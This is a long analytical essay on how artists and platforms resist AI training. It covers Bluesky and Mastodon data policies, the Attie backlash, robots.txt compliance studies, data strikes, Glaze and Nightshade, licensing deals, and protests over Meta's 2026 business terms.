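Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' When Scraping Data for AI Training* reports that some users reacted to the proposal with alarm because they thought Bluesky was going back on its promise not to train AI on their posts. The writer Molly White thought they had misread the proposal, which would let people express a preference about copying that was already happening. She worried that it depends on goodwill, since some AI companies had already ignored websites' instructions to their crawlers or used pirated books. She still thought it was a sound foundation for later enforcement.

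Bluesky has not deployed the signals. In 2026, the developer ngerakines still describes them as a proposal, and wants it to distinguish between training on a post and looking it up to answer a question. *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo*, by bnewbold.net, includes a settings page and a modified Bluesky app. But Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) does not mention the signals. It calls the components for public data broadly complete and gives priority to "permissioned data", meaning posts that only chosen people can see. Such posts would stay out of the firehose, which would suit a small critique group but do little for an illustrator who posts so that art directors can find her.

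In June 2025 the organisation that develops Mastodon announced terms of service that banned scraping user data to train large language models. The terms covered only the two servers it runs itself, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, and were due to take effect on 1 July, according to Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training*. Users objected to other parts of the terms, not the ban. As Connected Places' *Fediverse Report* explains, these included a permanent licence over people's posts, which would survive even if they deleted their accounts, and a clause forcing disputes into arbitration. By 20 June, Mastodon (2025) had put the new terms on hold.

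The organisation started again, with free help from Neil Brown, and published a draft for comment in October 2025. The new terms took effect on 31 August 2026. In *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, Kollmann (2026) writes that they set out who owns posts and what rights other servers have over them. The announcement does not mention AI training, which leaves it unclear whether the 2025 ban survived.

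Even a clear ban would cover only part of the network. When someone on another server follows an artist on mastodon.social, that server receives copies of her posts, and a collector could take them from there. Each server can write its own rule, and some have. Breuer, Waehner and colleagues (2024) searched server rules for words related to research, scraping or consent and found matches on 508 servers, or 11.62%. The search terms included "copy" and "study", so some of the matching rules were probably unrelated to data collection. After AI bots raised attempted sign-ups on datasci.social by more than 1,000% in a few weeks, Szell (2026) announced that the server now accepted "only human users", adding, "They won't care, but it's now explicit."

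### Who moved there, and why

The most obvious explanation for Bluesky's hostility to AI is its membership. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* links the network's growth to the end of invitation-only membership, Brazil's ban on X between August and October 2024, and departures from X after the US election that November. X's AI terms took effect ten days after the election, so sign-up figures can't show which of the two drove people away. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* says a significant number left because of AI training rather than politics, but gives no count. Game development trends were among the largest non-political topics on the network, which suggests that many people who make things for a living were posting there.

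Truth Social, owned by Donald Trump's media company, is a rough comparison, since its users also left Twitter for political reasons but are mostly on the right. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social that contained AI-related words. They had GPT-5 extract about 34,000 claims from 20,000 posts, half from each network, and rate each claim's attitude to AI. They grouped the claims by subject, kept 30 subjects discussed on both networks, and had GPT-5 list where users of the two networks agreed and disagreed.

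Brooks and Dupuis report that 64% of the Bluesky claims were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. A commenter, Jonny Spicer, objected that their own chart seemed to show 64% of Bluesky claims as *somewhat* negative and 15% as very negative, with a larger very negative share on Truth Social. Dupuis replied that this was worth pointing out, but did not say which version was right. A clear majority of Bluesky claims is negative on either reading (79% on Spicer's), but if he is right, the strongest hostility was on Truth Social.

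Dupuis called the work exploratory and fairly low-effort, but was much more confident that Bluesky had almost no favourable posts. Even a manual search found hardly any that clearly treated AI as a force for good. The Truth Social data was smaller and of lower quality, and heavier filtering of the Bluesky posts may have produced some of the contrast between the platforms. GPT-5 sometimes misclassified jokes as sincere opinions. The analysis also covers only people who post about AI, who may be angrier than those who don't.

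Bluesky and Truth Social users disagreed most about whether AI works and whether using it is immoral. Bluesky users tended to dismiss AI as hype and treat using it as a moral failing. They also ridiculed warnings about superintelligence, which some Truth Social users took seriously. Users of both networks distrusted technology billionaires, feared surveillance by governments and companies, and worried about deepfakes and AI's effects on people's thinking and mental health.

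Brooks and Dupuis do not list copyright or consent, the artists' main grievances, among their main points. Their method may explain this, because they kept only the subjects common to Bluesky and Mastodon, which would have excluded a complaint that only Bluesky users made. Still, a good deal of the hostility on Bluesky seems to come from a general distrust of the technology industry, which artists there share with non-artists.

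### Blocklists and the reaction to Attie

The launch of Bluesky's own AI product showed how the network's tools for excluding people work. On 28 March 2026, at a developers' conference in Vancouver, the company's founder Jay Graber and its technology chief Paul Frazee announced Attie, which builds feeds from users' plain-language descriptions of the posts they want to see. Attie runs on Anthropic's Claude and is a separate, optional app. At first, only people at the conference could try it. Graber presented it as a way to give users the power over feeds that other platforms keep for themselves. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* agreed that it would mainly benefit people who can't write code.

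Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, collects the replies, including one asking how to block Attie. TechCrunch reported that 125,000 users had blocked Attie's account within days, and most news stories repeated its figures. beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users* reproduces Mashable's version, which compared this with the account's 1,500 followers. By 31 March, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*, the account had 142,695 blocks and 2,259 followers, and only Vice President JD Vance's account had more blocks. When a user told Graber "we don't want it", she replied that they didn't have to use it.

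The number is large for a single account but small relative to the network, at about 0.3% of the 47 million registered users that 24matins' *Attie* (2026) reports for October. Many of those accounts are probably dormant, so a fairer comparison is with the roughly two million people who, by Brooks and Dupuis's estimate, used Bluesky each day. The number is about 7% of that group.

Not everyone who blocked Attie made a decision about it. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) argues that most blocks came through shared lists. Within hours of the announcement, the maintainers of lists with names like "AI Slop Blocklist" had added Attie, and every subscriber then blocked it automatically, often without knowing it existed. If so, a dozen or so maintainers may have caused most of the blocks. MediaCat also suspects that the lists played a part, but neither article includes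 a count of the blocks that came through them.

The argument is persuasive about Attie but less so about AI in general. People who subscribe to an AI blocklist have decided not to see AI accounts and let someone else choose which ones to block. The total number of blocks is therefore little evidence of Attie's merits, but it gives some indication of how many people want to avoid AI accounts altogether.

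Blocklists also affect who uses Bluesky. After the dataset dispute, users put Hugging Face researchers on anti-AI lists because of where they worked, and Yan, who had nothing to do with the dataset, ended up on one too. Several AI researchers told Yan that they were pausing their use of Bluesky or no longer wanted to join. Like the bans on art subreddits, the blocklists make opinion on the network look more unanimous than it otherwise would.

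People on the other side of the dispute also use shared mute and block lists. Yan started one for accounts that were both anti-AI and abusive. A large account on the list shared it with about 20,000 followers, and strangers soon began leaving anti-AI comments under Yan's Thanksgiving message. Some asked to be added to the list.

Lists can deepen hostility to AI in this way but, like anti-AI forums, they attract people who already feel it, so they don't explain well how it started. The same is true of particular incidents. Some of van Strien's critics already had "No AI" in their profiles when he uploaded his dataset, and the list-keepers had set up their categories before Attie existed. These incidents gave people a target and a reason to act, and reduced the goodwill Bluesky had earned by promising not to train on posts.

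That loss was visible in October 2026, when Bluesky extended Attie to build websites, games, quizzes and polls. The German technology site heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) remarked that the company was promoting the update on X and not to its own users. *On Attie, atproto, and AI* (dame.is), an essay by a developer who builds apps on the protocol, reports that users dug out posts from 2025 in which Bluesky had mocked other companies for adding AI features nobody wanted. The developer thought they had overreacted. Bluesky's mission had always been to get many independent apps built on the protocol, and by October more than 1,000 were in daily use. In the developer's view, AI coding tools had made that growth possible, so the network's survival might depend on something that much of its membership hated.

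### What users accept when someone asks them

Some people who post about AI on Bluesky say the site is less hostile than its reputation suggests. One of them, after more than a year of posting, estimated that the active AI community there numbered in the thousands, including artists and professors. This user advised newcomers to stop opening with an apology, since it invites the hostility they expect, but agreed that opponents were a vocal majority. Yan also found AI researchers who kept patiently explaining their work after the dataset dispute, though it was unclear whether the critics who had blocked them would ever see the explanations.

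Interviews bring out more variation in opinion than public posts do. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Bluesky and Mastodon between June and August 2026. The researchers described seven uses of generative AI, from writing a post to curating a feed, and asked what would change each person's mind. Few interviewees took a position for or against the technology as a whole. Several were comfortable with AI that corrected grammar or shortened a post, because the writer's meaning would survive, but wary of AI that turned a few notes into a post or made a picture for it. Some welcomed translation and automatic image descriptions for blind users, which help more people join in.

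Who controlled the system often mattered as much as what it did. One interviewee thought it was mostly good to let users adjust their own feeds by conversation, but less good if a profit-seeking company controlled the feature. Another preferred a small model on a local machine to one that sent private messages to OpenAI or Anthropic. Attie lets users direct it themselves but depends on Anthropic's model, so it does well by the first interviewee's standard and badly by the second's, a mixed result that a blocklist can't record.

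The interviewees had volunteered to talk about AI for an hour, and 12 of the 20 had technical experience with the platforms, so they were probably more patient with the subject than most users. But even those with firm objections gave conditions for accepting AI.

Mastodon's volunteers do the moderating, so they have more practical reason than ordinary users to want help. *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who run servers on Mastodon and five similar networks. The operators rejected AI that would act on its own, but they could imagine using it to provide context on disputes, coordinate with other servers and ease the strain on moderators. If AI were used, they wanted a person to be accountable for every decision, decisions to be reversible, the system to be transparent,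 each community to choose its own settings, and the handling of members' data to be tightly limited.

One of Mahinpei and colleagues' interviewees, a Mastodon user who helps run a server, called the social costs of generative AI "pretty indisputable" and its benefits unclear. The interviewee also complained that developers keep building AI tools without finding out what people on the network want, but said that lower energy use, or a fair way of getting consent and paying for training data, could change some of their opinions.

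## How opposition changes access to training data

Creators who object to AI training can try to keep their work out of it. They can post notices asking AI companies not to copy their sites, choose hosting firms that block the companies' crawlers, hide or delete work, alter images so that models learn the wrong thing from them, or insist on a paid licence. Nearly all of these methods work better for organisations that own large websites than for individual artists, whose pictures are mostly on sites that someone else controls.

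### Notices to crawlers

AI companies collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and save copies. Since 1994, site owners have been able to list the pages that particular crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, so a site owner could refuse it with two lines of text. Crawlers can still ignore the file and copy the pages it lists.

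The best-known count of refusals is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. They examined 14,000 of the sites behind three open collections of text that developers use for training, and followed the sites' robots.txt files from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models read) came from sites that fully refused at least one crawler run by an AI company or web archive. A year later the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the team's software misread about a tenth of the files, an error the team has since corrected.

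More recent counts cover other parts of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the million most visited sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) uses a crawl of 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

| Source | What the figure covers | Date | Share refusing AI crawlers |
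|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All text in three training collections | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Text from the largest sites in those collections | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most visited sites (GPTBot only) | September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The thousand most visited sites (GPTBot only) | September 2025 | 25.2% |
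| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | 0.7–3.8% |

The low figures in the last row don't mean that refusals have fallen. Big, professionally run sites refuse far more often than small ones and supply much of the text in training collections.

Many of the refusals on small sites are platform defaults rather than the owners' decisions. In the Czech Republic, 78% came from a single e-commerce platform, Shoptet, which in late summer 2026 began adding a line against AI training to its customers' files unless they chose otherwise. Without that default, the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.8% to 0.8%. Among the companies Lawenda studied, refusals switched on by default covered 60% to 95% of a company's customers' sites, while those that customers had to switch on themselves covered at most 2.1%. Counts of refusals therefore partly reflect platforms' default settings,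 and a rise in them doesn't necessarily mean that opposition has risen.

Website owners can use robots.txt to name crawlers but not purposes, so they can't easily allow search engines and archives while refusing AI training. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares newer proposals that let them do so. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search and refuse training. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a similar scheme called AI Preferences that can cover a single page or file. Bluesky has also proposed signals of this kind. A protocol called TDMRep also lets owners publish the terms on which others may mine their content.

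Few sites have adopted any of these apart from Content Signals. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, at most 1.7% of refusals relied mainly on TDMRep. DeviantArt was the first to propose a "noai" tag for web pages, and Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

### What artists control on their own sites

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited through artists' professional networks, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. Among the 38 who already knew about it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

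The researchers then looked at 1,182 personal websites of members of two American artists' associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists who paid for Wix had edited it. ArtStation used the same robots.txt for everyone and did not disallow AI crawlers in it, although the site put a test in front of all automated visitors. Carbonmade, a small portfolio host, disallowed GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler on all its customers' sites.

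Squarespace offered a single button that added ten AI crawlers to the file, and 49 of the 293 artists there (17%) had pressed it. That is far below the share who said in the survey that they wanted such protection, but far above the 0.19% that Lawenda found among Squarespace customers in general in five European countries two years later. The places and dates differ, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless artists object more than most website owners. Still, most of this strongly opposed group didn't press the button, which suggests that a host's default matters more than its customers' opinions.

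### Which crawlers obey

To test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two websites that disallowed them and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Common Crawl. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, downloaded the file and ignored it.

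Crawlers that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked about it were much less likely to follow robots.txt. The researchers triggered visits from 23 such crawlers, which outside companies run for apps inside ChatGPT, and 20 never checked robots.txt. Companies say they don't train on pages their assistants fetch, but a page can still enter training data if a company trains on users' conversations.

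In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found less compliance among bots in general. They logged visits to 36 university websites for 40 days. On one site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some violations that seemed to come from crawlers that generally comply came from other bots using those crawlers' names.

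A refusal in robots.txt probably stops most of the large American companies from collecting a page directly for training. It is much less effective against everyone else, and it doesn't affect copies on other sites. When Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues removed every site that refused AI crawlers from a large training collection (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025), the share of documents containing a long passage also found on nytimes.com fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, because other sites had republished the articles. Fan art is even harder to track because other people repost it constantly.

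### Blocking by hosting firms

A hosting firm can go further and refuse to send a page to a crawler. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, offers this as a one-click setting, including on its free plan. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new sites whether they want to block AI crawlers.

Blocking is stronger than a notice because it works even on crawlers that ignore notices, but the firm has to be able to recognise the crawler. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's blocking button on their own site, it stopped 17 AI crawlers, a list Cloudflare had not published. A bot that presents itself as an ordinary browser can get past this kind of list. Google also uses one crawler for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it will disappear from Google's results. An owner who wants to refuse training but stay in the results has to ask Google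 through robots.txt.

In late 2024, only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting researchers could determine had turned on blocking of AI crawlers. Artists benefit mainly when their host blocks crawlers for them, as Carbonmade and ArtStation do.

### Hiding and deleting work

Archive of Our Own lets writers lock a story so that only logged-in members can read it, which keeps out any crawler without an account. In 2025 someone uploaded a scrape of millions of the archive's stories to Hugging Face, and it contained only stories that were open to the public. Locking also shuts out readers who haven't registered, and a determined collector could still sign up for a free account. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* mentions fan writers who took public stories down, and others who wrote sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data.

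Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, 169 of whom had taken some action against AI. Common actions were posting less, posting smaller versions of pictures, and moving to platforms that promised protection. All of these can reduce the visibility that brings illustrators commissions.

Deleting work online has little effect on copies that collectors already hold or on what a trained model has learned. LAION-5B is a partial exception because it consists of links, so anyone who downloads its images today will not get the deleted ones. Courts and regulators can occasionally force a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

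### How large a data strike has to be

A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply data, by deleting it, hiding it or no longer posting. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that seriously damaging Netflix's system would take a strike by about 30% of subscribers, or 55 million people.

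The number is so large because each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before. A developer who already has a lot of data therefore loses little when some of it is removed. A common rule of thumb is that a model's error is proportional to *N* raised to a small negative power, where *N* is the amount of training data. Suppose the power is −0.1 and an image model trains on all 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B. If a share *f* of them is removed, the error is multiplied by (1 − *f*) to the power −0.1.

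| Who withdraws | Pictures removed | Share of the data | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 illustrators, with 500 pictures each | 5 million | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| One picture library | 100 million | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Six such libraries | 600 million | 10.3% | 1.1% |

If 10,000 illustrators withheld their work from training, which would be very hard to organise, users of the model would not notice. It would take more than a million illustrators to raise the model's error by 1%. Six companies could cause the same increase by withholding their data, and they could coordinate much more easily.

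Experiments on text give similar results. Fan and colleagues trained one language model on a full collection and another on the same collection without the sites that refused crawlers, which made up 8% of the tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge, the first model averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6. Medical knowledge, however, fell sharply without the medical publishers that refused crawlers, since few other sites could replace them. The models had 1.5 billion adjustable weights, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may make better use of rare material.

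A small group can therefore matter if it supplies most of what a model could learn about a subject. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures an image model needs before it can imitate an art style or a face. They took sets of 400 styles or people, counted how often each appeared in the training data of three older versions of Stable Diffusion, and had the models generate 1,000 pictures of each. The resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject.

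A niche style might have only 40 illustrators, each with 25 pictures in the training data, or 1,000 in all. If 35 of them had withheld their pictures, 125 would remain, which is below the threshold, and the model would probably fail to imitate the style. They would have withheld only about one in every seven million pictures in the training data. Van Gogh's admirers could not do this, because the data contains about 213,000 images of his work.

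The tactic has limits even for the 40. It works only if they act before anyone collects the pictures and fans haven't reposted them. Withholding may keep a style out of the general model, but a determined imitator can still teach an existing model that style with a few example pictures. The estimate also assumes that all styles are about equally easy to learn. But 40 people who know one another can at least organise. In a larger strike, each artist who hides her portfolio loses clients, while any benefit is shared with artists who kept posting. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this free-rider problem through research on collective action, from older work on shared resources to recent studies of organised attempts to steer algorithms.

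Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, suggest giving data to a competitor with better practices, a tactic more suited to small groups. The 10,000 illustrators' 5 million pictures would be a tiny share of LAION-5B, but a developer with only 20 million licensed pictures would gain a quarter more data and, on the same rule of thumb, cut its error by about 2%. This helps artists whose objection is to scraping, but not those who don't want image generators to exist.

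### Altering images so that models learn badly

Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from a group at the University of Chicago, let artists post pictures that are less useful for training AI models. Glaze makes small changes to an image's pixels that people barely notice but that cause a model to detect a different style. A model trained on an artist's glazed charcoal portraits might learn to associate her name with something closer to abstract painting. Nightshade is more aggressive because it distorts what a model learns about a subject. A model may process an image that looks like a dog to people as if it showed a cat, and training on enough of these images captioned "dog" will damage the model's ability to draw dogs.

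Data poisoning of this kind needs far fewer participants than a strike. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering less than 1% of the training data meaningfully changed the behavior of systems that sort images or text. Artists have also taken it up, and about 120 of the 203 surveyed by Liu and colleagues used Glaze. The share among all artists is probably much lower, because Shawn Shan, who led the development of Glaze, helped run the survey, and the survey spread through networks of artists already worried about AI.

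Glaze prevented models from copying a style in its developers' own tests, but work presented in 2025 weakened both Glaze and Nightshade. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and colleagues, showed that easy steps such as enlarging a picture with ordinary upscaling software removed much of the protection that Glaze and similar programs gave. Hanna Foerster and colleagues then built LightShed, which recognises nearly every picture that Nightshade has altered, works out the alteration and subtracts it.

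Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose their protection when they post a picture, while an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it. Artists can't add stronger protection to copies that other people already hold. The tools still make imitation harder, which will deter some imitators. A developer that detects poisoned pictures may also find it simpler to discard them than to clean them, which is a success for an artist who only wanted to be left out of the training data.

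### Paid licences, and platforms that sign them for their members

Some AI companies pay for access. Between August 2023 and October 2024, Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that stopped refusing GPTBot, many of them after their owners, including Stack Exchange and Condé Nast, which publishes *The New Yorker* and *Vogue*, announced deals with OpenAI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 but refused those of its rivals. These publishers' refusals look more like an opening position in a negotiation than a rejection of AI.

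An individual illustrator has no such bargaining position. Her few hundred pictures are worth almost nothing to a general model, for the reasons in the strike example, and negotiating with her would cost a company more than the pictures are worth. Companies deal instead with whoever controls millions of works at once, which is the platform when members post their own work there.

A platform's terms of service usually give it a licence to use members' posts, so it can allow AI training on them even if the members object. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024. Moderators of its art forums can ban AI pictures but have no say over the company's contracts. Stack Exchange licenses its members' answers to AI companies, though it suspends people for posting answers written by AI. When some members deleted or defaced their answers in protest at its deal with OpenAI, moderators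 restored the text and suspended some of the accounts.

Platforms have some justification for selling members' work for AI training, because they pay for the servers, their members accepted the terms, and AI companies would get much of the material anyway by scraping it without paying anyone. But members accepted those terms to publish their work, often years before anyone was selling it for training, and they rarely receive any of the payment. Liu and colleagues found that Adobe's and ArtStation's terms said the companies did not use customers' work to train generative AI or license it for that purpose. Wix's terms allowed it to train its own tools on customers' content.

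Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research company, argue that a training licence is a bad deal even for an artist who can get one, because she consents once to every future use of the model, and a developer can then train the next model on its output without needing her work. They propose asking for permission each time a user requests something that draws on a particular artist, so that she could, for example, allow private use and forbid advertising. Sony owns a very large music catalogue and would benefit from such a system, but an artist whose name never appears in a request would gain little.

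### Publishers do most of the blocking

News organisations account for much more of the text restricted from AI than artists do, although reports on these restrictions often mention angry artists. Longpre and colleagues found that nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites in their data came from sites that fully refused a crawler by April 2024, up from 3% a year before. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of news outlets refused GPTBot in 2025, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites.

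Newspapers block AI crawlers mostly for commercial reasons. People may not visit a paper's site if a chatbot has already summarised the article, and refusing access can lead to a paid deal. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) reports that about 75% of top publishers blocked AI crawlers from mid-2023. It compares publishers that had blocked them with those that had not yet done so or never did, and estimates that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7% within six weeks. Visits fell by a similar but less certain amount among a panel of people whose browsing a research company records, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots. The drop most likely happened because chatbots stopped mentioning the papers. Some publishers later let the crawlers back in.

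Artists may face a similar penalty if clients start using chatbots to find illustrators, but nobody seems to have measured it. Artists' direct effect on the supply of training data has been small. Their indirect effect is probably larger, because hosting firms and platforms that want artists as customers have reasons to offer blocking, and ArtStation and Carbonmade already do some blocking for all their users. Because publishers are responsible for so much of the blocking, a rise in restricted data is weak evidence about what artists want.

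### Costs to archives, researchers and small developers

Refusals also affect people who don't build commercial AI. Historians and social scientists use Common Crawl's free copies of the web, as AI companies do, and many site owners refuse its crawler to keep those companies out. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes replacing robots.txt with enforceable terms, repeats a warning by Longpre and colleagues that robots.txt gives owners no way to separate a commercial training crawler from an archive's. In April 2024, sites that refused the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, held 3.2% of the tokens from the largest sites in one collection.

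When sites refuse crawlers, research based on web archives becomes less accurate. Lawenda drew 10,000 addresses at random from the official register of Slovak websites and found that a list built from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that refuse its crawler tend not to be on the list. Research that uses Common Crawl to study opposition to crawling will therefore underestimate it.

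The training data that remains available may also be of lower quality. About 55% of news outlets with a high rating for factual accuracy refused GPTBot in 2025, against under 4% of those with a low rating. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 editions of FineWeb, an open training dataset that draws on Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while text from hyperpartisan sites increased. The share of text that counted as educational rose slightly, however, so the loss seems to be greatest in news.

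These costs support an argument that closing the web favours the richest companies. They copied most of it before 2023, at a time when hardly anyone refused. They can also pay for material that has since been closed off, as OpenAI has done, while a university or a start-up can't. Google has another advantage because a site that wants search traffic can't block its crawler. If artists succeed in closing the web to everyone who can't pay, they may strengthen the companies they most dislike.

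Wealthy developers have the clearest advantage in access to recent news, medical publishing and other material that few sites hold, and that advantage is likely to grow as more owners sign exclusive or expensive deals. Old copies of the web, by contrast, aren't exclusive to large companies, and anyone can download FineWeb for free. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in its educational subset comes from sites that now refuse Common Crawl. The experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that a small developer can choose to respect those later refusals with almost no loss of general ability, at least in small models. Early refusals also affected the market leader most. In April 2024, sites that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from the largest sites in one collection, while those that refused its smaller competitor Cohere held 4.9%.

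*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests, in its title, that creators could address both problems by negotiating as a group. A collective licence with low fees for researchers and small companies could pay artists without shutting out all but the largest buyers. Its artists would have to agree to it, and those who don't want their work used for training at any price would have to be free to stay out.

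## How protests change what companies do

A large AI developer would hardly notice if most artists withdrew their work. But companies need artists as customers, suppliers and the people whose pictures draw an audience. Protests that threaten one of those relationships have sometimes changed a company's plans. In the five disputes below, artists did not always cause the change, and it did not always last.

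### Meta's terms for business accounts

Meta could already train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts before October 2026, when it proposed terms that also covered the websites of anyone using its platforms for business. A potter with an Instagram business account and an online shop would have authorised Meta's crawlers to collect whatever was in the shop. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause, which also let Meta "create test credentials", meaning accounts made to get past a login. According to Kubicki's *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026), the terms applied even to businesses that had never bought an advert. There was no opt-out, and anyone who kept using Meta's products for business would have accepted the terms.

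Meta denied planning a land grab. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other sites, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said it was only combining crawling permissions previously spread across several documents. The lawyers who criticised the clause were describing what the text would allow, so they and Meta could both have been right.

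Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America in Oklahoma, called for a "Meta blackout" in which artists would stop posting for a week. Artists could also stop buying ads or, if they were willing to lose their followers, close their accounts. 凤凰网 describes a Wisconsin photographer, Samantha Waldron, who deleted her Facebook pages, removed outside links and most of her posts from Instagram, and switched her business account there to a personal one. The new terms covered only business accounts, so switching would have protected her website better than a pause in posting.

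The order of events matters for deciding who deserves the credit:

- 15 October: Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, reports on the terms.
- 16 October: Meta deletes the word "train" and limits the uses of crawled content to "advertising and business products".
- 22 October: Wimberley launches the protest.
- 23 October: Meta moves the start date from 30 October to 20 November.
- 28 October: Stone promises to consult publishers before any change, and a Norwegian court suspends the terms.
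- 30 October: the pause in posting begins, and Britain's competition regulator announces an investigation.
- 5 November: Meta's notice says the changes "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20".
- 6 November: the pause in posting ends.

Meta deleted "train" before both the first delay and the artists' protest, since Tameez's timeline includes a Nieman Lab report on the deletion dated 17 October. Bot Mutiny also dates the deletion to 17 October, but Cole places it after the first delay. The posting blackout was due to begin a week after Meta moved the start date, so it can't explain either concession. By the time it began, Stone had already said that the consultation might push the terms beyond 20 November.

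News publishers were the most prominent opponents. Their American trade body, the News/Media Alliance (2026), called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal" on 16 October. A group of 180 media companies brought the Norwegian case, and according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry* (2026), the association supporting them represents papers with about 97% of the country's newspaper circulation. The Association of American Publishers argued that by asking for permission, Meta had implicitly admitted that it needed it. A group campaigning for an open web complained to the British regulator, and a Brazilian court also blocked the terms. Two American senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked Meta to withdraw them. Advertisers objected too. "We've heard publishers' feedback," Stone wrote when he announced the consultation.

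Some coverage, such as InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026), credited Meta's postponement of the terms entirely to pressure from the creative community. Artists probably did add to the pressure, and small communities noticed the problem early. Hutchinson's *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns* (2026) links to a news site for steampunk creators that had drawn attention to the crawling paragraph. But publishers could afford lawyers, and Meta had regulators to answer to. Meta would probably have delayed the terms without the artists, but probably not without the publishers.

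Meta's pause on its updated business and ad terms left the older rules in place. Southern (2026) notes in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that advertising terms in force since August 2025 let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. An illustrator who has paid to promote her online shop may therefore have already agreed to much of what people were protesting. Instagram's terms also license her posts to Meta, as Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won’t stop Meta AI from using your content* explains, so if she stops posting for a week, she withholds only that week's pictures.

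### ArtStation

ArtStation belongs to Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*. In December 2022, artists noticed AI-generated pictures among the popular work on the site's front page. They responded by repeatedly posting an image of a red "no" symbol across the letters "AI" until it filled the page. Most wanted the site to ban generated pictures, or at least to stop promoting them and to keep members' work out of training data.

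Few of the artists could risk deleting portfolios that art directors used to find them, but they could disrupt ArtStation's front page for everyone. A recruiter looking for a character designer that week would have seen rows of identical protest signs, which hurt ArtStation without any artist having to leave.

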